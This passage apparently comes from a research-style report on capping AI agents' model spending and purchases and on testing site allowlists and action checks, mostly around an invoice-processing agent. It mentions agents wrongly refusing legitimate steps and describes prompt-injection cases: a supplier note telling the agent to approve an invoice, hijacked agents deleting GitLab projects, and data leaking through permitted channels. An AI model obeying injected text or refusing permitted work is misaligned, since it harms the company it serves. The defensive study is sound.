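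Providers charge by the token, usually at a higher price for output than for input. Before a call, the runtime can count or estimate the input tokens, but the length of the output is not yet known. The input also grows during the run because the model keeps no memory between calls, so the runtime resends the history each time, including earlier screenshots and actions.

Let *c* be the number of tokens in the first call and *g* the number that each step adds. Call number *k* sends *c* + *g*(*k* − 1) tokens, and *n* calls together send:

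```
total input = n·c + g·n(n−1)/2
```

The second part grows with the square of *n*, so in a long run, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the cost. The flat rate of 5 cents a step used so far ignored this. Suppose the first call sends 5,000 tokens, each step adds 1,500, and a million input tokens cost $4. Leaving out the output and any discount for repeated text, the run costs:

| Step | Tokens sent | Cost of this step | Total so far |
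|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 2.0 cents | $0.02 |
| 10 | 18,500 | 7.4 cents | $0.47 |
| 23 | 38,000 | 15.2 cents | $1.98 |
| 24 | 39,500 | 15.8 cents | $2.14 |
| 40 | 63,500 | 25.4 cents | $5.48 |

A $2 cap therefore blocks the 24th step, well before the 40-step limit. Multiplying the price of the first step by 40 would have given an estimate of 80 cents for the whole run.

The company could raise the cap to $5.50, but shortening the history is cheaper. If the runtime starts a fresh conversation every ten steps, between invoices, the four conversations cost $1.88 in total and all 40 steps fit within the current cap. The agent loses little, because it doesn't need to remember the last invoice to enter the next one.

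Providers may also charge less for text that they have recently processed. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study of agents that overspend, puts Anthropic's price for a reused system prompt at a tenth of the normal rate. The discount lowers the average bill, but the runtime should still budget for the full price because the provider may no longer have the text stored.

### Reserving the most a call can cost

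A runtime that checks the balance only after each call can't detect an overrun until it has happened. In the example, it would find 2 cents left after step 23, allow another call and finish at $2.14. Larger calls can cause much larger overruns. One incident in Khan's study involved calls of up to 2 million tokens. At the price above, one call of that size would cost $8, four times the invoice agent's cap.

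The remedy is to set money aside before each call and correct the amount afterwards:

1. Count the input tokens, choose a maximum for the output, and work out the most that the call can cost.
2. Refuse the call if that amount is more than the balance.
3. Otherwise subtract it from the balance. This is the reservation.
4. Make the call, and send the output maximum along with it so that the provider enforces it.
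5. When the provider reports the actual usage, return the difference to the balance.

Step 11 of the invoice run, for example, sends 20,000 tokens, which cost 8 cents. If the company limits the output to 2,000 tokens at $20 per million, the answer can add at most 4 cents, so the runtime reserves 12 cents. The answer takes only 300 tokens, or 0.6 cents, so the runtime charges 8.6 cents and returns the other 3.4 cents.

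*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents that separates budget checks from reservations. A check rejects an operation that cannot fit into the budget, but it doesn't set aside any of the budget, so another operation can then use the same allowance. A reservation records the operation's maximum usage in a database before it starts, and the record survives a crash.

Some calls end without a clear result. The connection may break after the runtime has sent the prompt, in which case the provider may or may not have processed it and charged for it. Agent libOS settles reservations as follows:

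| What the runtime knows | What it charges |
|---|---|
| The call certainly never started | Nothing |
| The call ended and the usage is known | The actual usage |
| The call may have started, and nothing better is known | The maximum |

Zhang does not accept a timeout, a missing reply or a crashed process as evidence that nothing happened. This rule can end a run early, since ten timeouts on calls with 12-cent reservations would use up $1.20 of the invoice agent's budget even if the provider had billed nothing. Counting lost replies as free would be more dangerous, because an agent stuck in a loop of timeouts could keep calling the model without reducing its recorded balance.

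For the invoice agent, the whole procedure could be:

```
def call_model(prompt):
    most = input_cost(prompt) + MAX_OUTPUT * OUTPUT_PRICE
    held = budget.reserve(most)       # an error if it does not fit
    try:
        answer = provider.call(prompt, max_output=MAX_OUTPUT)
        actual = cost(answer.usage)   # an error if usage is missing
    except NeverSent:
        budget.release(held)
        raise
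    except Exception:
        budget.charge(held, most)
        raise
    budget.charge(held, actual)
    return answer
```

If the runtime has no price for the model, `input_cost` should raise an error to prevent the call. A default price of zero would let every call through. Agent libOS counts calls, tokens and other resources, but Zhang notes that its counters do not represent money. A company using it to enforce a dollar limit would have to add the prices.

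When money is short, the runtime can also ask for a shorter answer. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MeterRouter*, built a program that answers questions with a small team of models, each question having its own budget. Before each call, it converts the remaining money into a limit on the output:

```
output limit = (money left − input cost − reserve for a later call)
               / price of one output token
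```

The price in the last line includes the cost of having the next model read the text. If 9 cents are left, the input costs 8 cents, output costs $20 per million tokens and there is no later call, the model could write 500 tokens. The program also sets a minimum length and skips any model for which the remaining budget would not cover it. The invoice runtime would need such a minimum, because an answer cut off in the middle of an action costs money and is useless.

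Xu and colleagues tested budgets between 0.1 and 5 cents a question on five benchmarks, and at least 99.98% of questions stayed within budget at every level. The rare overruns happened because the program estimated the number of input tokens from the input's size in bytes, using one formula for all models, although each model divides text into tokens differently. Counting tokens with each model's own method would fix this. These were short question-answering tasks with at most five agents, so the result is stronger evidence that the arithmetic works than that a long desktop run would stay within budget.

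### Agents that share a budget

A check without a reservation fails when two agents use the same balance at the same time. Suppose 20 cents are left and two sub-agents each want to make a call that costs 12 cents:

| Event | Check only | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent A asks | Balance 20 cents: permit | Reserve 12 cents, leaving 8 |
| Sub-agent B asks | Balance still 20 cents: permit | Balance 8 cents: refuse |
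| The calls finish | 24 cents spent | 12 cents spent |

Each check in the middle column was correct when the runtime made it. The reservation helps only if the runtime reads the balance and subtracts from it in one indivisible operation. Otherwise both sub-agents could read 20 cents before either reservation reduced the balance. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes the second request wait until the first finishes.

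Agent libOS also charges each operation to the agent that performed it and to every agent above it. A main agent with $2 therefore cannot increase its budget by starting sub-agents, as with Docker's shared budgets.

Khan reproduced the race with three agents that called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same moment. Each call cost 0.023 cents, so three calls cost 0.069 cents. Khan ran each version 30 times:

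| Version | Cap | Agents that could call | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 0.06 cents | 3 of 3 | 0.069 cents | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, lock and reservation | 0.06 cents | 1 of 3 | 0.023 cents | 0 of 30 |
| A fixed share for each agent | 0.06 cents | 0 of 3 | Nothing | 0 of 30 |
| A fixed share for each agent | 0.10 cents | 3 of 3 | 0.069 cents | 0 of 30 |

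Khan's summary lists three disciplined versions without an overrun, but the detailed results include a fourth, a shared balance with a lock, written in another programming language. This version adds little evidence on overspending because its three calls cost so little that they would have stayed under the cap without a lock.

In the third row, spending stayed under the cap because no agent could make a call. Each agent's share was 0.02 cents, but each call required a reservation of 0.031 cents. A shared balance with the same total had room for one call. Fixed shares prevent one agent from spending the whole budget, but they can leave money that no agent can spend. A shared balance with reservations suits sub-agents whose needs are hard to predict.

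Khan had switched off the random element in the model's output, so the 30 repetitions were nearly identical and are weaker evidence than they look. They show how the race works, but not how often it occurs in practice.

Khan wrote the fixed-share versions in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or uses it again after giving it away. Three translations of the unlocked version failed to compile, so a programmer who forgot the lock would be protected from the mistake. With a single agent, no other agent can spend from the budget at the same time, and a four-line Python counter matched the Rust version, with no overruns in 30 runs. The invoice company has one agent, so a simple counter with reservations is enough.

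### Sixty-three reported overruns

Khan also catalogued 63 confirmed incidents of agents overspending from 2023 to 2026, drawn from a survey of 21 projects for building or running agents. Another 47 entries document a missing or defective spending limit without a confirmed overrun: 28 admissions by project maintainers, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

In the most expensive incident, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Another user lost $235 in four days because a fault made Claude Code repeatedly try to shorten its own history. Retry loops are the most common type of cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 entries.

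To find the reports, Khan looked at projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and discuss faults. Each project needed at least 1,000 stars, which users give as a kind of bookmark, and either a cost limit or a discussion with a complaint about overspending in its title. Khan then searched the projects' discussions for words such as "runaway", "budget" and "infinite loop". In the first round, a language model filtered about 950 candidates before Khan read them, and about 8% remained. In the second round, Khan searched by hand and kept about 83% of the candidates.

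This method cannot show how common overspending is. Khan chose projects partly because somebody had complained about their costs, and nobody knows how many runs ended without a complaint. The catalogue also leaves out closed products and discussions in other languages. As a partial test, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without using any cost keyword and found possible cases in 12 of them, so the search words alone are unlikely to have produced the pattern. However, only one person judged those cases, and the share of projects with a complaint does not measure how often runs overspend.

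A second person, who had not seen Khan's decisions, also sorted the entries into four types: fixed faults, unfixed faults, statements by maintainers and feature requests. The two agreed on 89% of 113 ratings. Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When two raters assigned the entries to eight causes, kappa was only 0.44, so the figure of 27 retry loops is approximate. The kappa of 0.84 does not directly confirm the figure of 63 either, because Khan used a different classification to separate confirmed incidents from the other entries.

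The catalogue is good evidence that overspending recurs across independent projects and that some users have lost money. The invoice company can't use it to calculate its own risk.

### When the estimate is wrong

A reservation has to be at least as large as the real cost, so a careful runtime overestimates. Khan's default method, which estimates tokens from the number of bytes and adds a safety margin, reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average across 5,190 calls. A few very high estimates raised that average, and the median was only 2.5 times.

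The runtime returns the excess after each call, but a large reservation can still end the run early. In the invoice example, with a cap of $2:

| Reservation compared with the real cost | Steps completed | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 23 | $1.98 |
| Twice as much | 22 | $1.83 |
| Six times as much | 18 | $1.28 |

Khan also tried an estimator that learns from earlier calls, which reduced the median reservation to 2.1 times the real cost. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer brought the reservation close to the real cost but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call. That delay is acceptable for the invoice agent, which takes 15 seconds a step, and the smaller reservations allow it up to five more steps for the same $2.

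Underestimates are more serious, because they let spending pass the limit. Some models generate reasoning text that the user never sees but pays for. Khan reports that this hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the output maximum in the request does not limit it. The mathematical guarantee of Khan's program holds only if the provider enforces that maximum, so it does not apply to these models. Khan recommends limiting the reasoning through the provider's own settings and treating the runtime's budget as a second layer of protection. The rules may differ between providers, so the company should find out whether its model's output maximum includes reasoning tokens.

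The provider can also report too little usage. Khan points to four discussions about missing or wrong usage figures in Pydantic AI, another toolkit for agents. If the user cancels an answer while it is still arriving, the final figure may never reach the runtime. Khan simulated the effect with 1,000 sessions for each degree of under-reporting, all with a cap of 2 cents:

| Real usage compared with the report | Sessions over the cap | Average excess |
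|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | None |
| Twice as much | 666 | 14% |
| Five times as much | 1,000 | 138% |
| Ten times as much | 1,000 | 354% |

The runtime cannot detect the error from the reports alone. Comparing its total with the provider's bill after every three calls reduced the average excess in the third row to 23%, though 593 sessions still went over. If a provider's reports are unreliable, the company can also charge every reservation in full, so that the limit no longer depends on them. The agent then gets less work done within the same budget.

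### Caps in the runtime, in a proxy and at the provider

Many existing tools stop an agent too late to enforce a strict spending limit. Khan gave six arrangements the same task, in which an agent kept retrying after an error, with a cap of 2 cents. Three limited the number of rounds, one checked the cost in the agent's own program after each call, and one made the same check in a proxy, a separate program that forwards calls to the provider. All five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs, while the sixth, Khan's own program, which uses reservations, never exceeded it.

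The limits on rounds failed because a round has no fixed price. With other models and a cap of 0.54 cents, spending under such limits reached almost 14 times the cap. The toolkits did not promise a dollar limit, but Khan included them because developers use their round limits to cap spending. The two cost trackers allowed one call too many because they refused further calls only after the total had passed the cap.

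When a check happens is a separate question from where it runs. A proxy can reserve money before each call too, and then the main difference between the places is what each of them can see:

| Place of the cap | What it can limit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | One run or one sub-agent, even across several providers | Calls that do not go through the runtime |
| Proxy | All calls made through the proxy, from any program | Calls made directly with the provider's key |
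| Provider | An account, or a part of one | Cannot set a separate limit for each agent in a run or add up spending at several providers |

Khan considers the provider's cap the strongest within its scope, because no program on the customer's side can bypass it. According to Khan, OpenAI offers spending limits for an organisation and Anthropic for a workspace, a division of a customer's account. AWS can withdraw a service automatically when spending passes a threshold. A limit on the output of a single call is also hard to bypass, but it does not limit the number of calls.

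The invoice company can combine a $2 cap in the runtime with a monthly cap at the provider. With 21 working days, the runs cost at most $42 a month, so a provider cap of $50 leaves a little room. If a fault disables the runtime's counter, the agent can spend at most what remains of the month's $50. The agent needs its own workspace, because a single stuck run in a shared one could also use up the budget for the company's other programs.

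If the company also uses a proxy, only the proxy should hold the provider's key. An agent that can read the key can call the provider directly and bypass both the proxy's limit and the runtime's.

### Billing by the step

Some vendors charge a fixed price for each step, which makes the limit much easier to enforce. During the preview of computer use in Copilot Studio, Microsoft charged five Copilot Credits a step, however many clicks and keystrokes the step contained. In Microsoft's example, an agent opens a timesheet site, selects a new timesheet, fills in three fields and submits the form. The task costs 20 credits for four steps, because filling in the three fields counts as one step.

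Microsoft sells 25,000 credits for $200 a month, so a step that uses five credits costs 4 cents. A run of 40 steps would use 200 credits, or $1.60, and the last step would cost the same as the first. The runtime could therefore calculate the maximum cost before the run started, and the step limit would also limit spending. The growing history would still cost Microsoft money, but it would not affect the customer's bill.

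The five-credit rate was a preview price, and Microsoft has since released the feature in full. Collab365's *Microsoft starts metering Copilot agents and Cowork with pay-as-you-go credits*, a report on changes in September 2026, still lists a rate of five credits for an "agent action" but does not mention computer use. A company should check the current rate before it converts a budget into a step limit.

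### Money that the agent spends on purchases

A cap on spending for model use does not limit what the agent buys. If the invoice agent ends up in the supplier's shop and orders 1,250 items, the step costs a few cents, but the order may cost thousands of dollars. Model use and purchases therefore need separate limits, and the payment processor is in the best position to enforce the limit on purchases.

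The invoice agent should buy nothing, so the safest arrangement is to store no card in its browser and give it no access to the company's payment accounts. An agent that orders office supplies needs a way to pay, but it doesn't need the company's card number. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, part of a specification for purchases through AI agents, replaces the card with a payment token, a code that works only within set limits. For a purchase of up to $50, the limits could be:

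```
reason:               one_time
max_amount:           5000
currency:             usd
merchant_id:          office_supplies_inc
checkout_session_id:  cs_123
expires_at:           2026-10-07T18:30:00Z
```

If a payment token is tied to one shop and has an expiry time, someone who steals it can't use it at another shop or after it expires. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes such tokens as single-use and limited to the purchase the user approved. The payment company Adyen requires a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time in every request, so a developer can't accidentally create an unlimited token by leaving one out.

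The amount is in the currency's smallest unit. A value of 5000 means $50 but 5,000 yen, because the yen has no smaller unit in this format. A programmer who multiplied every amount by 100 would allow 100 times too much spending in yen.

A lost reply is less of a problem here than with model calls, because the developer can attach a unique key to the token request so that repeating it doesn't issue a second token. If a later request reuses the key with different limits, the service returns an error.

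These tokens suit a purchase where the shop and basket already exist. If nobody will be present to approve the basket, the user has to agree to limits in advance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* handles this with mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. The user first approves an open mandate that constrains the purchase. The agent later fills a basket, signs a closed mandate for that exact basket, and has to present both mandates.

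The merchant then checks that the basket meets the user's constraints. The credential provider, which holds the payment details, checks the payment mandate before releasing them. If a card network is involved, it checks the mandate too. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires these checks to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model to communicate. If a merchant cannot complete a check, it must return an error, so a constraint that its software does not recognise should block the purchase.

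AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. It also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate unless the previous one has been rejected, since an agent could otherwise use one permission to approve several baskets. The agent may be the attacker and ignore this rule, so a company should test whether its credential provider refuses the second payment.

Even if each purchase has a limit, the total can exceed the budget. Ten tokens of $50 allow $500 of spending, even if the company meant to spend $100. To prevent this, the program that requests the tokens can use the same method as for model calls. It reserves $50 from the purchasing budget for each token and returns $6.80 if the order costs $43.20. If a token expires unused, the program can return the full $50, but only after the payment company has confirmed that no charge is pending.

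Payment limits also miss orders placed on account, which many suppliers let business customers pay for later. An agent signed in to such a supplier's website could order 1,250 items without a card or a token, and only the list of allowed websites or the supplier's own order limit could stop it.

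## How much harm do these policies prevent, and what do they cost in useful work?

The invoice agent can do anything that invoices.example.com permits within its limits on sites, applications, steps, time and money, so it can still make some expensive mistakes without breaking any of those limits.

### Harm inside the limits

The simplest harm that these policies miss is a wrong entry. If the agent reads $1,250 as $12,500 and saves it, the company may overpay by $11,250, even though the site and application are both allowed and the run is within budget.

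Outsiders can also cause harm on a trusted site. AWS's warning about injected text on such sites applies to the accounting site if suppliers can attach notes to their invoices. A supplier could write a note telling the agent to mark the invoice as approved, and the agent could do so without leaving the allowed pages. AWS therefore also tells developers to monitor the agent and review its actions, especially when it processes user-contributed text.

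Data can leave through an allowed service. If the accounting site can email a copy of an invoice to any address, the agent could send the day's invoices to a stranger without opening another site. Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, point out that data can also leave through direct messages and reviews on other sites, and argue that limits on whole domains are probably not enough for a web agent.

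Small losses can build up over many runs. One duplicate charge of $40 a day comes to $10,000 over 250 working days, and no single run would look unusual. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in a rule that lets an agent check out any shopping cart under $50, since two carts of $49 would both pass. It proposes a counter that persists between requests, so the rule can allow one checkout and refuse the second. The invoice company would need to keep a total between runs, for example to enforce a monthly maximum for each supplier.

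### The closest tests of a destination limit

The obvious experiment would run a browser agent on the same tasks and attacks with and without a list of allowed sites, and count the successful attacks and finished tasks. Three topic searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering papers from June 2025 onwards, found no such experiment. The searches did not cover the wider web or the news, so one may exist elsewhere.

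Meng and colleagues explain why it would be hard to test how much harm a list of allowed sites prevents. The only open-source benchmark they found for complete prompt-injection attacks on browser agents, WASP, covers two websites. Its attacks are fixed in advance, and when the researchers repeated them, they succeeded less than 17% of the time with OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% of the time with four other models, which leaves little for a defence to prevent. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) has much stronger attacks. Attacks that had worked on only a few percent of tasks reached success rates of up to 95.41% after they were revised in response to the agent's behaviour. But that benchmark is mainly about detecting injected text, which is a different defence from a list of sites.

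Because the attacks were weak, Meng and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab. Their program, ceLLMate, inspects the requests that the browser sends, so it can distinguish a click that reads a page from one that deletes a project. The policy allowed the agent only to read and write issues, which are GitLab's problem reports, and it blocked all 12 attacks.

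This is good evidence that a check outside the model still works when the model is hijacked. It doesn't show how many attacks such a policy would stop in practice, because the researchers chose attacks that required a forbidden action. A policy that simply allowed GitLab would also have stopped fewer of them, because several of the scripts did their damage on GitLab itself, for example by deleting a project or adding the attacker as a collaborator. The researchers left out WASP's attacks on a copy of Reddit, where the harm comes mostly from the content of a comment that the agent is allowed to post.

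*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) includes a smaller test that comes closer to measuring a destination limit alone. It ran selected actions through a policy without an agent. The policy blocked all six prohibited actions and none of the 14 legitimate ones, but it missed both cases in which data left through a permitted channel, because it checked where the data was going and did not check what it contained. With only 14 legitimate actions tested, the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

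The same study suggests that how much a refusal disrupts useful work depends on whether the task needs the refused action. In its pilot, the agent finished the legitimate task in every attack run where a defence had blocked something, because the task did not need the blocked action. Two harmless runs failed because a defence blocked an upload that the task required. For the invoice agent, a refusal at the supplier's shop would have almost no effect on the work, but a wrong refusal at scans.example.net would stop the whole day's work.

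### Limits that ask the user

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested SOPGuard, a program that labels everything the agent reads with its origin. If the agent is about to write that data into a page from another origin, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user.

Such a rule is needed even without an attacker. When the researchers put a private page in a frame inside another page and asked the agent to fill a text box on the outer page with a summary of everything it saw, it copied private data into the box in every run. SOPGuard cut unauthorised transfers to zero, both in this test and under attack. Runs took 2% to 6% longer with it, and the researchers found no statistically significant change in the share of tasks completed.

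However, a transfer that the user approves does not count as a violation. Zero violations therefore means zero harmful leaks only if the user refuses every harmful request, and a user who always clicks "Approve" would leak the same data as before. The experiment shows that the program prompts the user at the right moments, but it does not test whether users make good decisions when prompted.

### Limits within a page

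Villa and Tan's Prismata restricts what the agent can see and do on each page. A language model decides whether the task requires each button, link or field. The model sees only the task and the part of the page's structure that leads to that element, so a review elsewhere on the page cannot influence the decision. Ordinary code then removes or disables whatever the task does not require.

The researchers tested it with three kinds of injected text on WebArena, a set of working copies of common types of website. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the injected content.

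| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

Without an attack, Prismata lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Under attack, Prismata raised the rate by 18.5 points. If fewer than about 15% of runs are attacked, the agent therefore completes less work with Prismata than without it. A company might still accept that loss, since this calculation leaves out the harm prevented.

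Prismata also raised the estimated cost of model use on 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62. A list of allowed sites needs no model calls, so it would be much cheaper to run, but it could not have stopped an injected review from triggering an action on the same site.

### Checks on individual actions

Two studies from 2026 tested runtime checks more extensively. They tested rules about actions, such as whether a customer may cancel a ticket, rather than lists of allowed sites. The mechanism is similar, though, because a program inspects each proposed change and can refuse it before it happens.

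*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and changes bookings in a database. The agent's instructions contain the airline's rules, but its tools carry out any correctly formed request, so an agent that cancels a non-refundable booking gets no error message. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

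The researchers added four checks in ordinary code. Across 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

The checks differed greatly in quality. The researchers counted a block as wrong if the benchmark's own solution included the blocked action:

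| What the check requires | Blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The booking qualifies for cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| The agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| The baggage change follows the allowance | 42 | 40 |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 0 |

About a fifth of the blocks were wrong, mostly because of the baggage check. In a trial with five checks, success rose when the researchers removed the baggage check and fell only when they removed the cancellation check. A company that tested its checks only as a group would see the overall gain and could easily keep a check that lowered success.

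The checks did not help everywhere:

- In τ²-bench's retail section, the tools already refuse most forbidden changes. Success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a programming error that kept blocking requests after the agent had corrected them.
- On BFCL, a benchmark of how well models use tools, the check never blocked anything in 200 tasks. Success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.
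- On one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

The retail result suggests that the invoice company should not spend effort on checking for duplicate invoices in the runtime if the accounting site already refuses them. A second check would add little and could introduce errors.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same checks, but this result comes from a single run. The checks were also designed to fail open to avoid false blocks, so the study can't show how much useful work would have been lost by failing closed.

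### Adding a model's judgement

In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a language model turns the company's policy into Python functions and yes/no questions before the agent starts work. The functions check facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. A separate model, Kev, answers the questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation, and gives a probability for each answer. Kev's finding that a condition failed counts only if its probability is at least 95%.

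When a check flags a change to the records, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its proposal up to twice. The next proposal goes through unchecked, so a faulty check can't block the agent forever. But an agent can also get a forbidden change through by persisting, so this design would be unsuitable for a fail-closed limit.

The researchers tested eleven models and ran each task three times. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose for all eight models tested, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On the airline tasks, four models improved and two got worse. On BFCL, all nine models improved, by between 0.1 and 9.6 points.

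The telecom gain is weak evidence for limits, because the check designed for those tasks stops agents from giving up too early. The gain also disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer. In another test, they sent changes back for reconsideration whether or not anything was wrong with them. GPT-4.1 gained nothing from this, but gpt-oss-120b gained as much as it did from the full system. Having a second attempt may therefore have helped gpt-oss-120b more than the system's judgment of whether a change was wrong.

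In the study's test of 260 proposed airline changes with known answers, Kev wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 good ones (1.3%) and caught 32 of the 101 bad ones. The code flagged 1.4% of correct changes after an automatic repair, down from 11.3%. Each flag was a request for revision, so the share of good changes that were never made was probably lower. A separate check on handing the customer to a human performed much worse, flagging 26% of handovers in airline conversations that had otherwise gone well, and was switched off for those tasks.

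Of the 101 bad changes, 42 broke none of the rules that the questions covered. They were wrong because the customer had wanted something else.

### How much good work do checks refuse?

It is easy to confuse the share of refusals that are wrong with the share of good actions that are refused. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 990 are good and 10 are bad. A check that refuses every bad action and 1% of the good ones will make about 20 refusals, and half of them will be wrong, even though it lets 99% of the good actions through. In the airline study, a fifth of the refusals were wrong, while Kev's 1.3% is the share of good actions refused.

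The arXiv searches found no measured rate for a list of allowed websites, but several studies have measured other lists and policies. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) had a language model write a list of allowed tools for each task. In replays of recorded runs, the list cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 9.6%. The researchers estimated that success on normal tasks would fall from 67.1% to 60.1%. That estimate counts every task with a blocked action as a failure, although a live agent might have found another way to complete it. The intervals around the two task success rates also overlap heavily.

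The same study compared this with other defences. A classifier that looks for injected text cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 7.9%, but the share of normal tasks completed also fell, to 42.1%. With a filter that had a model choose the relevant tools before the run, 6.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 69.7% of normal tasks. This favours limits set in advance over attempts to recognise attacks, at least for tools.

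Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in detectors. The most sensitive of their five missed at most 1% of pages with injected text, but wrongly flagged between 6% and 44% of clean pages, depending on the type of site. An agent processing invoices would rarely finish if it stopped at every false alarm.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested an allowlist of request types, with a model deciding whether each request fitted. This setup wrongly blocked about 3.7% of harmless requests. Adding a blocklist raised that to 8.2% and slightly lowered overall accuracy. Some of these wrong refusals come from the model's judgement, which isn't needed when a policy only compares host names.

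Denial rates may overstate or understate how much useful work a policy disrupts. *AGATE* (2026) recorded 8 denials across 6 of 11 harmless file tasks. Five came from legitimate reuse of content, two from file names that matched by mistake, and one from a rule working as written. The paper did not measure how many of the tasks failed. *LivePI* (2026) combined two layers of defence, including a policy check, and reported no successful attacks. On a set of 123 ordinary tasks, the defence sent 0.89% of cases for review and blocked 0.11%. These cases must be smaller units than tasks, since 0.11% of 123 is less than one.

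If a policy wrongly refused even 1% of steps and the runtime stopped at the first refusal, about a third of 40-step runs would end needlessly. The amount of useful work lost therefore depends mostly on what happens after a refusal.

### When the list itself is wrong

All these figures depend on the policy being written correctly. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) examined developers' lists of commands that their agents were forbidden to run. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists, depending on the operation they were meant to block, omitted at least one command that could perform it.

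These are blocklists, which permit anything their developers forget to block. But the result also shows that developers often do not notice when a list permits too much, which can happen with an allowlist too. In Nova Act, for example, the list of allowed local file paths is empty by default, which keeps the agent away from local files, but the single entry `"*"` opens every path. AWS advises developers to keep the secure defaults unless a task specifically needs something else.

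An allowlist entry that permits too much is hard to notice because every run still succeeds. The invoice company therefore has to test its list with destinations the list should block, as well as the ones the company needs.

### Which arguments have data behind them?

Critics argue that lists take too much work, that users approve everything, and that broad entries defeat the purpose.

Some of these policies take much more work to write than others. In Villa and Tan's study, an expert took about 20 hours to label the elements of 20 pages by hand. Nobody could maintain such labels for a large part of the web. Lists of sites are much shorter, and a model can draft them. Meng and colleagues asked three models which sites a task required. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right on all 205 tasks that involved one site, while GPT-5.1 got 14 wrong, mostly by leaving out the site. All three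 were right at least 99% of the time on tasks with two or three sites. Because the tasks mentioned the sites they needed, the test does not measure whether a model would also find the hosts used for sign-in or scanned documents.

None of these studies measured whether users approve everything, though the claim is plausible. Wang and colleagues were concerned about the same problem and designed SOPGuard to avoid unnecessary questions that would frustrate users. Until somebody measures how people respond after dozens of requests, a company should not rely on approvals as its main protection.

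Broad entries necessarily weaken a list of allowed sites, because a list with an entry that permits every site blocks none. The study of command lists provides only indirect evidence of how often companies write such entries.

Defenders reply that a limit bounds the damage even when the model is deceived. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection usually makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling out any class of attack, and that even a low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. Logic and some data support the defenders, since Meng and colleagues' policy held against 12 fully hijacked agents. But how much damage is still possible depends on what the agent can do on the allowed sites. The worst case is small for an agent that may only read a catalogue, but one that may approve payments could still cause large losses if the list of allowed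 sites is its only limit.

The defenders have the better case for the invoice agent, whose list is short and whose wrong refusals usually do little harm. Their case is much less clear for a personal assistant that works across dozens of sites, because the policies could block a lot of useful work and nobody has measured how much.

The invoice company can measure both the harm prevented and the useful work lost on a test copy of the accounting site. To measure the harm prevented, it can use Meng and colleagues' method and replace the model with a script that attempts forbidden actions, so the result doesn't depend on finding an injection that fools the model. To measure the work lost, it can count wrong refusals during normal work. If about 300 legitimate actions produce no wrong refusals, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Eight runs of 40 steps would provide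 enough actions, but the company should spread them over several weeks in case failures cluster.
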